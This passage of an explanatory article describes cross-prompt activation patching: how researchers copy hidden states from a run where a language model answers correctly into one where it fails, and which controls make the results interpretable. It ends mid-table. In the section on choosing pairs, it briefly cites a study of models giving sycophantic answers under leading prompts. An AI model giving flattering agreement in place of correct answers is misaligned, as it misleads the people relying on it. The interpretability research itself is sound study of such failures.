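# Cross-prompt activation patching to find where language models lose correct answers

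## What does it mean for a model to lose an answer it has?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from everything before it. Whether it answers a question correctly can depend on how the question is phrased. A model may correctly state that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which band played its first gig there. Researchers can study such failures with cross-prompt activation patching. They copy part of the network's internal state from a run in which the model answers correctly into a run in which it fails, and check whether the model then answers correctly. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computation.

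The Oasis example comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, in which Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how common the problem is, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, two of which ran in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, yet without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent. Missing one of the four questions counts as a failure, so this figure includes facts the model recalls for some questions as well as facts it never recalls. Patching needs facts of the first kind, because it requires one prompt that gets the correct answer and one that does not.

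*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a similar result for questions that offer a right candidate and a distractor. One version of Claude made about 61 percent of its errors on items where it had correctly answered both underlying factual questions when asked them separately.

### One prompt through the network

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" to explain these networks to non-experts. The model should continue it with "Rome".

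A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama 3.1 70B splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the network then updates the vector at every token position, layer by layer. The vector at one layer and one position is called a hidden state. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so it computes 352 hidden states for an eleven-token prompt to predict a single token.

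Each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $h'_\ell$ is the state after attention adds its output, and MLP is the feed-forward part. The running sum at a token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel through which all the layers exchange information. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it, and the paper reports hints that some components do this.

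The attention part consists of many attention heads working in parallel. Each head reads from the residual stream at one position and writes to it at the same position or a later one. In the Colosseum prompt, the model predicts the next token from the state at the last position, which starts out as the vector for the preposition "of". Anything the model has stored about the Colosseum can reach that position only through attention heads. Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit these layers with much of the retrieval of stored facts. Plausibly, early heads gather the four fragments of "Colosseum" at the last fragment, feed-forward layers there add what the model has stored about the building, and a later head carries the city to "of".

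In the last step, unembedding, the model multiplies the final state at "of" by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. A standard formula then converts the logits into probabilities. If the model gets the answer right, "Rome" has the highest probability.

### Two ways to read a hidden state

A researcher can apply the unembedding step early, to a state from the middle of the network. This technique, called the logit lens, shows which tokens the model would rank highest if computation stopped there. When Lincroft and colleagues applied it to a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the layer-20 state at "Tower" ranked "France" first and "Paris" third.

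A middle layer need not store information in the format that the output step uses. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) tests a prompt on Dickens's "best of times", which the model completes with "worst". Under the logit lens, the relevant machinery appears only in layers 9 to 11, and everything earlier looks like noise. A tuned lens, which first learns a translation from each layer's format into the final one, picks it up six layers sooner. The logit lens is even less reliable in early layers, where *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that it mostly returns uncommon tokens, probably because the vocabulary contains so many of them. The tuned lens is also biased, because its training pulls every layer's reading towards the model's final output. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) adds that any method that reads through the vocabulary misses computation in the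 attention patterns and in directions that the unembedding matrix ignores. If "Rome" does not show up at layer 10, that is therefore weak evidence that the model has not retrieved it.

A probe does not depend on the output format. It is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on hidden states with known labels (such as true or false) and then tests on new states. High accuracy means that the property is decodable, so the states contain enough information to recover it, but not that the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues note that a state can hold information from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a probe can rely on something merely correlated with the property. A common check is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. This detects a probe flexible enough to fit arbitrary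 labels, but not one that reads a real signal the rest of the network does not use. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent, since it may be in a form too complicated for the probe.

### The gap between internal and external knowledge

The best-known measurement of lost answers comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They defined knowledge as ranking. Take a question, a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and let some function $S$ score each answer using information from the model. Knowledge of the fact is then the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

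$$K = \frac{\text{pairs with } S(\text{correct}) > S(\text{wrong})}{\text{all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer}}$$

Knowledge is external if $S$ uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer or of replying that a proposed answer is correct. It is internal if $S$ may also use hidden states. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which an internal score exceeds the best external one.

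They tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, had another model grade them, and added the true answer if it was not among them. They computed the internal score with a linear probe. To keep the probe from learning the facts itself, they removed overlaps between training and test questions and trained it on questions the model could already answer, pairing the right answer with a wrong one from the same model.

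The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative improvement was 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. In 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The share fell to 7.2 percent under a stricter count, which also required that no other wording of the right answer had appeared and that the model gave the true answer a probability below 1 percent.

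One of their examples is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.01 and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. When the researchers had it judge proposed answers instead, it rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally likely to be correct. The probe ranked both Volvo answers highest, which counts as perfect knowledge even though the margin was small. It gave "Volvo" 0.080 and "BMW Group" 0.065, and no answer reached 0.5.

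A bigger complication is that the probe in *Inside-Out* reads the hidden state after the model has processed both the question and a candidate answer. This tests whether the model's states distinguish a correct answer it has been given from a wrong one. A model could make that distinction without being able to produce the answer from the question alone.

### Six explanations for one gap

What goes wrong between the stored fact and the stated answer? The candidates are:

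- The model never retrieves the fact in the failing prompt, although it does so in another.
- It retrieves the fact too late, after the layers that should have passed it on or built on it have already run.
- It retrieves the fact in time, and later layers then push a different answer above it.
- The answer is present in the hidden states to the end, but the output step fails to turn it into the stated reply.
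- The model has the answer available and withholds it, because its training or the prompt favours some other reply.
- The model had no answer to lose, and the probe supplied it, from its own training data or from cues in the text.

Researchers have found evidence for several of these on different tasks. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that displacement occurs when models count the characters in a word, reporting that probes can read the correct count but late layers suppress it.

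Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, describe a mild form of withholding. Their prompts allowed the reply "unsure", and blocking that reply raised the accuracy of Llama 3 70B on questions about well-known entities from 11.2 to 23.0 percent. They also report that Llama 3 8B ranked a correct token first for 17.2 percent of questions but had one among its top five for 57.9 percent. The 57.9 percent figure is probably too high, because any token sharing three consecutive characters with the answer counted as a match, and five tokens are more likely than one to include a match by chance.

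Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, think that most of what people call a model's hidden knowledge can be read from its outputs without a probe. They had a model with 0.6 billion parameters judge 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. It answered YES every time and was right half the time. A probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one in 96 percent of comparisons, and the difference between the model's logits for YES and NO did so in 89 percent. That difference was always on the YES side of the cut-off, and fitting a new cut-off raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the logits was less than one percentage point. When models wrote their conclusions out in full, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness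 at least as well as the probes did.

This does not refute the *Inside-Out* result. Gekhman and colleagues measured how the candidate answers to each question ranked, and a misplaced cut-off shifts all the candidates together without changing their ranking. Short names also offer fewer surface cues than whole sentences. Still, Villuri and colleagues show that a large gap between probe and answer can have causes other than hidden knowledge, and any claim based on such a gap now needs their comparison with the logits as a baseline.

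### Why a comparison of accuracies cannot decide

Suppose a probe finds the right answer in 90 percent of cases and the model states it in 50. Displacement, withholding, a faulty output step, or a probe that picked up the answer elsewhere would each produce these results. Late retrieval would too, if the probe reads a late enough layer. Even a complete failure to retrieve the fact is compatible with them if the probe is applied to text that includes the candidate answer, as in *Inside-Out*. Training a probe at every layer helps somewhat, since it shows at which layer the information becomes decodable. But it cannot show whether later computation depends on that information, which is where most of the six explanations differ.

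Finding that out requires changing the state and checking the effect on the output. One way is to remove the direction that the probe reads from and check whether the answers get worse. If they do not, the result is ambiguous, because the network may hold a second copy or reach the same answer by another path, as Barez and colleagues warn. Another way is activation patching, which replaces the state with one from another run. Lincroft and colleagues took the layer-20 state at "Tower", where the logit lens had ranked "Paris" third, and put it into the same layer of the Colosseum prompt. The model then completed that prompt with "Paris". The lens reading alone could not have shown whether later layers used the state. Patching into a failing prompt instead can test whether a state from a successful run is enough to restore the lost answer, and at which layers and positions.

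## How is a patch from a successful prompt into a failing one carried out?

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, correctly answered 80 percent of the questions in a reading comprehension test in English and 69 percent in Italian. The two versions are translations of each other, and the model got 148 questions right in English but wrong in Italian. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025) took these questions and copied hidden states from the English run into the Italian run to see which copies would correct the answer.

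Here the English question is the donor prompt, which the model answers correctly and which supplies the states. The Italian question is the recipient prompt, which the model fails and which receives them. Many papers call the two "clean" and "corrupted", or "source" and "target". Activation patching proceeds as follows:

1. Collect pairs of prompts with the same correct answer, and keep the pairs where the model gives that answer in one prompt and fails in the other.
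2. Run the model on the donor prompt and save its hidden states.
3. Run it on the recipient prompt and record how strongly it prefers the wrong answer.
4. Run the recipient prompt again, but at one layer and one position replace the hidden state with the donor's state from the same layer and the matching position. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
5. Measure how far the output has moved towards the correct answer.
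6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every layer and position of interest, and average the results over all pairs.

The model's weights and the text of the recipient prompt stay the same throughout. Step 4 changes a single vector, and this change can affect later layers and positions.

### Choosing the pairs

Two questions about the same fact do not always make a usable pair. In the Oasis example, their correct answers differ, so a state from the successful run might carry "Boardwalk", which the failing question already contains. A usable donor is another prompt whose answer is "Oasis", such as a rewording of the failing question that the model gets right.

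Patching also reveals only what differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find the components that handle the person, but it will miss those that recognise that the answer should be a country, because they do the same thing in both runs.

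The same donor can therefore produce different maps with different recipients. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) patches from a plain question into two altered versions. When the recipient has its answer labels swapped, patches have almost no effect before layer 17. When the recipient leads the model to a sycophantic answer, patches start to work around layer 12. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) uses this by patching between prompts that share only their language, only their subject, or only the relation they ask about (such as a country's capital). At some layers, the last token holds the relation and the language of the answer, but not yet the answer.

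Prompt pairs in which one prompt fails naturally are less controlled. An English and an Italian question differ in nearly every word, so a successful patch might have supplied the meaning of the passage or only the letter of the correct option. Distinguishing these possibilities requires controls, such as a patch from an unrelated English question with the same answer letter.

### Matching the positions

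Step 4 requires a matching position, which is easy to find if both prompts have the same number of tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), on how models recover from damaged input, patches only prompts with replaced or misspelled words and discards any pair whose token counts differ. Positions can also be matched if one prompt is shifted by a fixed number of tokens. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, Chen (2026) puts *m* learned vectors before a logic problem to make the model change its answer. This moves token *i* of the original prompt to position *i + m*.

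Translations and free rewordings have no such token-by-token match, so researchers align the prompts at particular positions instead. The two most common are the last token of the subject's name, which is the earliest point where the model has processed the whole name, and the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. *RomanLens* (2025) uses both positions for translation prompts. There, the word to translate is the subject, so for the French "soleil" the subject's last token is "eil".

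Ravisankar and colleagues made token positions comparable across languages by turning every question into multiple choice, with the same Latin letters labeling the options in every language. They then patched either the last token or the one before it.

If two prompts begin with the same words, their hidden states are identical up to the first difference, so copying states from one prompt to the other at those positions has no effect. Patching there therefore cannot reveal a fact that the model retrieves while processing the shared opening, even if the answer depends on it.

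### Deciding how much to copy

The most common choice is to patch the whole residual stream at one layer and position, which is the largest patch possible there. If a patch at layer 20 repairs the answer, layer 20 or an earlier layer supplied the necessary information.

To find out which layer is responsible, a researcher can copy only what one layer's attention or feed-forward part adds to the residual stream, or only the output of one attention head. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* patches head outputs at the last token and picks out the ten most effective heads in each half of the network. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream and then moving to smaller components. They also describe path patching, in which only one chosen later component receives the copied output and the rest of the network continues with the old value. This can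 show whether a head affects the answer directly or through another head.

Small patches often have small effects, so some researchers copy several layers or positions at once. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compares the same model with its reasoning mode on and off, on prompts where only one mode follows an instruction. It patches one component at one layer, across all matching prompt positions at once. Such a patch can restore what the model computed while reading the prompt, but not what it would have computed during its written reasoning.

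*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) patches one layer at a time and finds that no layer or band of layers stands out as the place where the correct answer could be recovered. This result is consistent with either a process spread over many layers or a local one that single-layer patches miss. The paper calls for further tests, including patching several consecutive layers together.

Finer patches also cost more, since each one needs its own run. GPT-2 XL, an older model that researchers often use for such work, has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposes a shortcut that estimates all of them from two forward runs and one backward run:

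$$\Delta D \approx (h_{\text{donor}} - h_{\text{recipient}}) \cdot \frac{\partial D}{\partial h}$$

Here $h$ is the activation to patch and $D$ is any measure of the model's preference for the correct answer. The backward run computes the rate at which $D$ responds to small changes in every activation of the recipient run, and the formula applies the same rate to large changes. Nanda estimates that this reduces the computation about 30,000-fold in this example. The approximation is decent for the outputs of single heads but bad for whole residual states, so it can help researchers choose which heads to patch properly, but it cannot replace the usual first sweep.

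### Scoring a repair

The simplest score is the share of pairs in which the patch corrects the answer. A finer one uses the logits:

$$D = \text{logit(correct)} - \text{logit(wrong)}$$

The wrong token is normally the one the model chose in the failing run. $D$ is then positive in the donor run and negative in the recipient run. The restoration score is the share of the gap between them that the patch closes:

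$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{recipient}}}{D_{\text{donor}} - D_{\text{recipient}}}$$

In an invented example, $D$ is +4 in the donor run, −2 in the recipient run and +1 after the patch. The patch has closed 3 of the 6 points between the two runs, so $R$ is 0.5. An $R$ of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means full recovery. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* uses a similar score to study letter counting and treats negative values as a sign that a component works against the correct answer.

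The answer flips before $R$ reaches 1, because the correct token overtakes the wrong one when $D$ passes zero. In this example, that happens once $R$ exceeds 1/3, assuming no third token ranks above both. The threshold depends on the prompt pair. If the recipient run had been at −0.2, an $R$ of 0.05 would be enough. If the donor had been at +1 and the recipient at −6, it would take 0.86. A layer can therefore flip many answers with a low average $R$, or few with a high one, so it helps to report both the number of flips and the average $R$.

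$R$ can also rise without any recovery. If a patch damages the computation so badly that the model gives both answers the same logit, $D$ is 0 and $R$ is one third, although the patch has supplied no useful information. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this and recommend checking the correct and wrong answers separately. If the wrong answer's logit fell and the correct one's did not rise, the patch may only have damaged the computation.

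They still prefer the logit difference to probabilities, because what a component adds to the residual stream affects $D$ in roughly the same way whatever the starting point. Adding 2 to a logit, however, can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Logit differences also cancel out influences that favour both candidates equally, but not a general preference for one of them. Nanda found that GPT-2 Small has a fixed bias of about 1 logit towards "John" over "Mary", which is a third of the total difference in the example. This bias averages out if each pair also appears with the names swapped.

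This method assumes that the first token distinguishes the correct answer from the wrong one. If both start with the same token, $D$ is always zero. For longer answers, researchers can let the patched model write its whole reply and grade that instead. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* does this with an automatic checker that tests whether the patched reply follows the instruction that the unpatched reply broke.

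### Reading the grid

The sweep produces a grid of scores, like the invented one below for a 32-layer model. The two prompts name the same subject after differently worded openings. Each score comes from patching the whole residual state after the given layer, with $D$ at +4 and −2 as before.

| Layer | Last token of subject | Next word | Last token of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
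| 8 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 14 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| 26 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The first column begins near zero because the subject's name is the same in both prompts and two layers have barely processed it. By layer 8, the donor's state contains something that the recipient's lacks, and copying it is enough to flip the answer. By layer 20, it is too late to copy the state because most of the heads that carry information from the subject to the end of the prompt have already run, and the recipient's state had nothing useful for them to carry.

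The scores in the last column rise as those in the first column fall. Between layers 14 and 20, the useful information moves to the final position, apparently without first moving to the word in between. The score of 1.00 at the bottom is expected, because the model computes its output from the state patched there alone, so copying that state copies the donor's answer.

In this grid, a donor state from the subject position repairs the answer, plausibly because the failing run never retrieved the fact there. The state could also have helped in another way, for example by carrying a clue from the donor's opening words about what kind of answer is needed. The scores of neighbouring cells can't be added together. The states at layers 8 and 14 contain largely the same information, so copying both would not give a score of 1.05.

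Real grids often look similar. When Ravisankar and colleagues patched the second-to-last token of the Italian questions, the share of corrected answers jumped to 68.9 percent at layer 14 and dropped steeply after layer 25. Patches at the last token started to work at layer 16 and corrected almost everything in the final layer, as expected, because the model predicts the answer from that state. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) found a similar shift even in a language model without attention heads. Patches were effective at the last token of the subject up to layer 46, and at the last token of the prompt after that.

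### Patching in the other direction

A researcher can also copy a state from the failing run into the successful one and see whether the model loses the correct answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call copying from the successful run into the failing one denoising. Denoising tests whether the copied state is sufficient to restore the correct answer in that failing run, while noising tests whether the successful run needed its original state, so the two can give different results.

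Suppose two attention heads each carry the answer to the last position, and either one is enough. Neither head does this in the failing run, so repairing either one restores the answer. Breaking one head in the successful run changes nothing, because the other still works. Now suppose the model needs both heads, perhaps because one carries the subject and the other the property in question. Breaking either head in the successful run then removes the answer, and repairing only one in the failing run does not restore it.

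Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the second case with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the other prompt consists of random words, breaking identifies the head, the neuron and both input words. Repairing identifies only the neuron, because its output already includes the effect of the head, and patching it in makes the earlier steps unnecessary.

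For lost answers, the reverse patch, which copies activations from the failing run into the successful one, is especially useful when the failing run may contain something harmful. If late layers in the failing run push a wrong answer above the right one, copying their output into the successful run should make it fail too. If the failing run merely lacks the fact, copying the output of the same layers may have little effect. A failure after the patch is not enough to tell these cases apart, because the copied state might be harmful or might just lack something the answer requires.

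Networks can also compensate for damage. In research that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, later components made up for about 70 percent of a disabled component's effect. A very important state can therefore look minor when a researcher breaks it.

### Causal tracing, where researchers make the failure themselves

Patching uses the logic of causal mediation analysis, which Judea Pearl set out in 2001 and Jesse Vig and colleagues applied to language models in 2020. This analysis splits the effect of a cause by the routes it takes. If a drug prevents heart attacks partly by lowering blood pressure, the total effect is the overall drop in risk, and the indirect effect is the part due to lower blood pressure. In patching, the cause is the switch from recipient to donor prompt, and the intermediate step is the hidden state. $R$ is the indirect effect divided by the total effect.

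The best-known application is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues described in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They took 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", completed with "Seattle". To make the model fail, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name before the first layer, which lowered the average probability of the correct token from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. They then restored one hidden state at a time to its original value and let the noisy run continue.

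The final layers at the last token had a strong effect, as expected. Surprisingly, so did the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring a single state there, at layer 15, recovered an average of 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost.

Meng and colleagues then tested feed-forward and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer had a negligible effect, so they restored ten at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They also restored a state while keeping later feed-forward outputs at that position at their damaged values. Restoring early layers then no longer helped, but restoring later ones still did. They concluded that middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about the subject while the model processes the end of the subject's name.

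Sometimes an earlier token of the name mattered more than the last one. "Windows" mattered most for the maker of Windows Media Player, and "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric. Patching only the last token of the subject would miss such cases.

In causal tracing, the successful and failing runs use the same words, and the failing run fails because noise hides which subject the prompt is about. Restoring a state therefore shows where information about the subject passes through a network that would have answered correctly without the noise. In a natural failure, the model may identify the subject correctly and still give a wrong answer because something else goes wrong. The middle layers at the subject are a sensible place to look for natural failures, but causal tracing doesn't show that they happen there.

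### Choices that change the result

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the map depends on the method. They first changed how the model was made to fail, replacing the subject with a similar one (for example, the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum) instead of adding noise. For 145 pairs of prompts, they restored feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL, as Meng and colleagues had done. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but this peak was hardly visible with replaced subjects. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together. On some arithmetic tasks, however, replacement gave the sharper peak.

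Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces inputs unlike anything the model saw in training and so disrupts more than the information it is meant to hide. They tested sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". In GPT-2 Small, certain heads at the end of the prompt copy the name they attend to, and these heads normally give Mary 58 percent of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", the heads gave 26 percent to Mary and 21 percent to John. Restoring the earlier heads that guide this choice recovered only about half of the logit difference. When they replaced the name instead of adding noise, restoring the same heads recovered all of it.

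The results also depend on how the effect of a patch is measured. Restoring the last token of the subject had 4.3 times as much effect as restoring its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.2 times as much when measured by logit difference. Probability can also hide harmful components. When a name in the prompt was replaced, the correct answer had a probability of only 3 percent before patching, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 points. Zhang and Nanda missed one of two known harmful heads for this reason. The same problem affects any study of lost answers that measures repairs by probability, since the correct answer has a low probability in the failing run by design.

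Finally, they compared the effect of restoring several feed-forward layers at once with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. The joint patch's peak was 1.4 times as high as the sum for 3 layers, 1.75 times for 5 and 1.6 times for 10. The layers may do something together that none can do alone, or the joint patch may keep damaged information from passing between them. Either way, the peak from a ten-layer patch can only be attributed to the whole group, not to the layer in the middle.

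Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words rather than adding noise, measuring logit differences, and patching single layers before groups of layers. Cross-prompt patching of natural failures is realistic and avoids the problem with noise, because both prompts are ordinary text. But its results are harder to interpret, because two wordings of a question may differ in many ways at once, while replacing one name leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged.

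### When no clean donor exists

Sometimes no wording of a prompt makes it a reliable donor. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied models that had learned two contradictory facts about the same person, such as having attended two different universities. A prompt unlike the training text may fail to trigger the memory, and one close to it may trigger both facts. They first tried a donor prompt about another person who had attended the desired university. This worked, but the patch also brings in whatever else differs between the two people.

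Their alternative is cross-model patching, which they adopted from earlier research. They trained two copies of the same model on biographies of invented people. For 1,000 people, one copy saw two conflicting versions and the other saw only one. They then gave both copies the same prompt and patched activations from the copy trained without contradictions into the other. Positions are easy to match because the prompts are identical, but the two models must be closely related, since unrelated models may not store information in the same format. *Weight Patching* (2026) also runs the same input through paired models, because changing an instruction may change the task itself.

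Pham and colleagues counted how often the patch switched the conflicted model to the version the other copy had learned. They patched either the attention output of a single layer or the 30 heads that contributed most to the unwanted answer. They repeated the experiment with real-world facts from an existing dataset, to which they added false versions. The table shows the share of successful switches with the best layer for each model and dataset.

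| Model | Best layer, invented people | Best layer, real-world facts | 30 heads, invented people | 30 heads, real-world facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21% | 14% | 68% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62% | 43% | 81% | 53% |
| OPT 2.7B | 67% | 30% | 98% | 61% |
| Qwen3 4B | 59% | 27% | 92% | 35% |

In every model, the most effective layer was among the last few. For the invented people, cross-model patching worked about as well as patching from another person's prompt. The experiments on real-world facts used only cross-model patching, because no suitable donor prompts were found. Success rates were lower there, possibly because the original training data mentioned the same names in many other places.

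These switches differ somewhat from recovering a lost answer. Neither of an invented person's two universities is the true one, so a successful patch shows where the model settles on one version. Pham and colleagues also patched only attention, leaving out the feed-forward layers that Meng and colleagues had linked to recall. The method needs a second model that differs only in the relevant training. This is feasible when a known round of training caused the failure and an earlier version of the model still exists, but a model that has always failed on a certain wording may have no such counterpart.

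## What does a restored answer prove, and which controls does it need?

Suppose a patch at layer 20 turns a wrong answer into the right one. It is tempting to conclude that the failing run lost the answer at layer 20. That follows only if all of these are true:

- The failing run went wrong at layer 20 and not somewhere earlier.
- The donor's state contained the answer, not just something that helped the model find it.
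- The content of that state mattered, and an arbitrary vector would not have worked as well.
- Layer 20 would also come out best on other questions, and did not win by luck among the many places tried.
- The rest of the network processed the copied state in its normal way.

A patch can restore the answer even when one of these is false.

### Late layers restore almost any answer

By the late layers of the successful run, the state at the last token holds the finished answer. Copying that state into another prompt will usually make the model give the same answer, whatever went wrong there. At the final layer it always will, as the last row of the example grid showed. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that a patch at any other layer also always restores the answer if it copies every position and the two prompts have the same length. All later layers then receive the same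 input as in the successful run, so they must produce the same output. Such a patch scores 1 even at layer 2, so its score is no evidence about the failure.

The layer where the curve starts to rise mainly shows when a step happens in the donor run, and may not show where the recipient run went wrong. When Ravisankar and colleagues patched the last token of their Italian questions, answers began to recover at layer 16, which is probably where the English donor run selects an option letter. If so, an error in processing the Italian passage could occur at layer 5 and the curve would still start to rise at layer 16, because the English state at that position contains no letter to copy before then.

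The failing run can delay the layer at which patching starts to restore the answer. If one of its later layers overwrites the copied answer, only patches after that layer will work. To check whether the donor run forms the answer late or the failing run overwrites it, researchers can patch the same donor into a second run that fails for a known reason. The study of sycophantic agreement did this by swapping the answer labels.

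### Answer, instruction or disturbance

A model asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk might answer "The Smiths" instead of "Oasis". A patch could correct this error in three ways. It could carry over the word "Oasis" from the other prompt. It could carry over an instruction, such as "recall a band from its venue", which the model then uses to retrieve the answer. Or it could merely disrupt the computation that favoured "The Smiths", so that the model outputs the next most likely answer.

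All three look the same with an ordinary donor, whose answer is also "Oasis". We can distinguish them by using a different question with a different answer as the donor, such as one the model correctly answers with "Queen".

| What the patch does | Donor's answer is "Oasis" | Donor's answer is "Queen" | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the answer | Oasis | Queen | No recovery |
| Carries an instruction | Oasis | Oasis | No recovery |
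| Disturbs the wrong answer | Oasis | Oasis | Oasis |

If the model still answers "The Smiths" with the "Queen" donor, that donor's state supplied nothing useful. If it answers with a fourth band, the patch has probably damaged the computation. The test also needs the random vector, because the "Queen" donor alone cannot show whether a patch gives the model an instruction or only disturbs its computation.

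Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, used donors of this kind on 18 open models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. In one example, the donor prompt asks for the city in a story, and the recipient prompt asks something else about a story set in Paris. When the donor's last-token state at a middle layer was copied into the recipient run, the model answered "Paris". The patch had transferred the donor's question, and the model retrieved the answer from the recipient's story. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, patched models kept more than 70 percent of the probability they normally gave to the correct answer. The models retrieved the answer only in late layers, so patching those layers should transfer the donor's city instead.

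He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, made the test sharper by choosing prompts with three possible answers. They built small networks in which one module knows who holds each object, another knows where each person is, and the modules exchange messages. In the recipient's world, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the donor's world, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They then copied the first module's message from the donor run and asked the recipient where the football was:

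- "Room" means that the network ignored the message.
- "Kitchen" means that the message contained the donor's finished answer.
- "Hospital" means that the message contained only "Bill", and the second module looked up where Bill was in its own world.

They first tried the test on four networks whose design fixed where the computation happened. It identified the right mechanism in all 1,024 cases for each network. They also found two trained networks that differed only in their training data. One passed on finished answers and the other looked them up, but accuracy, cutting the channel and an ordinary patch gave the same results for both. The "hospital" case also illustrates that a useful state can carry an ingredient of the answer, rather than the answer itself or a general instruction.

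In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) tested different-question donors on arithmetic. They copied the outputs of attention heads from a run with step-by-step reasoning into one without it. Outputs from a different problem helped, though less than outputs from the same problem, and randomly generated activations did not reproduce the improvement. They conclude that the heads carry support for reasoning that is partly reusable across problems. The evidence is only suggestive, since they used 32 problems and a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

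### When a random vector works as well

In some settings, random vectors repair answers surprisingly often. In *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, Tai (2026) used maths problems that two models normally solve but get wrong when the prompt also contains a misleading riddle or examples with wrong answers. Tai replaced the last-token state at one layer while the model generated the first token of its solution, then let the model write the rest. The table shows the share of 100 problems that the model solved in each setting. Without a patch, this share would be zero, because Tai only included problems that the model got wrong.

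| Setting | State from the same problem, solved correctly | Random vector | Zeros | Correct run, different layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, riddle | 45% | 42% | 31% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, riddle | 40% | 42% | 20% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B, wrong examples | 70% | 52% | 52% | 12% |

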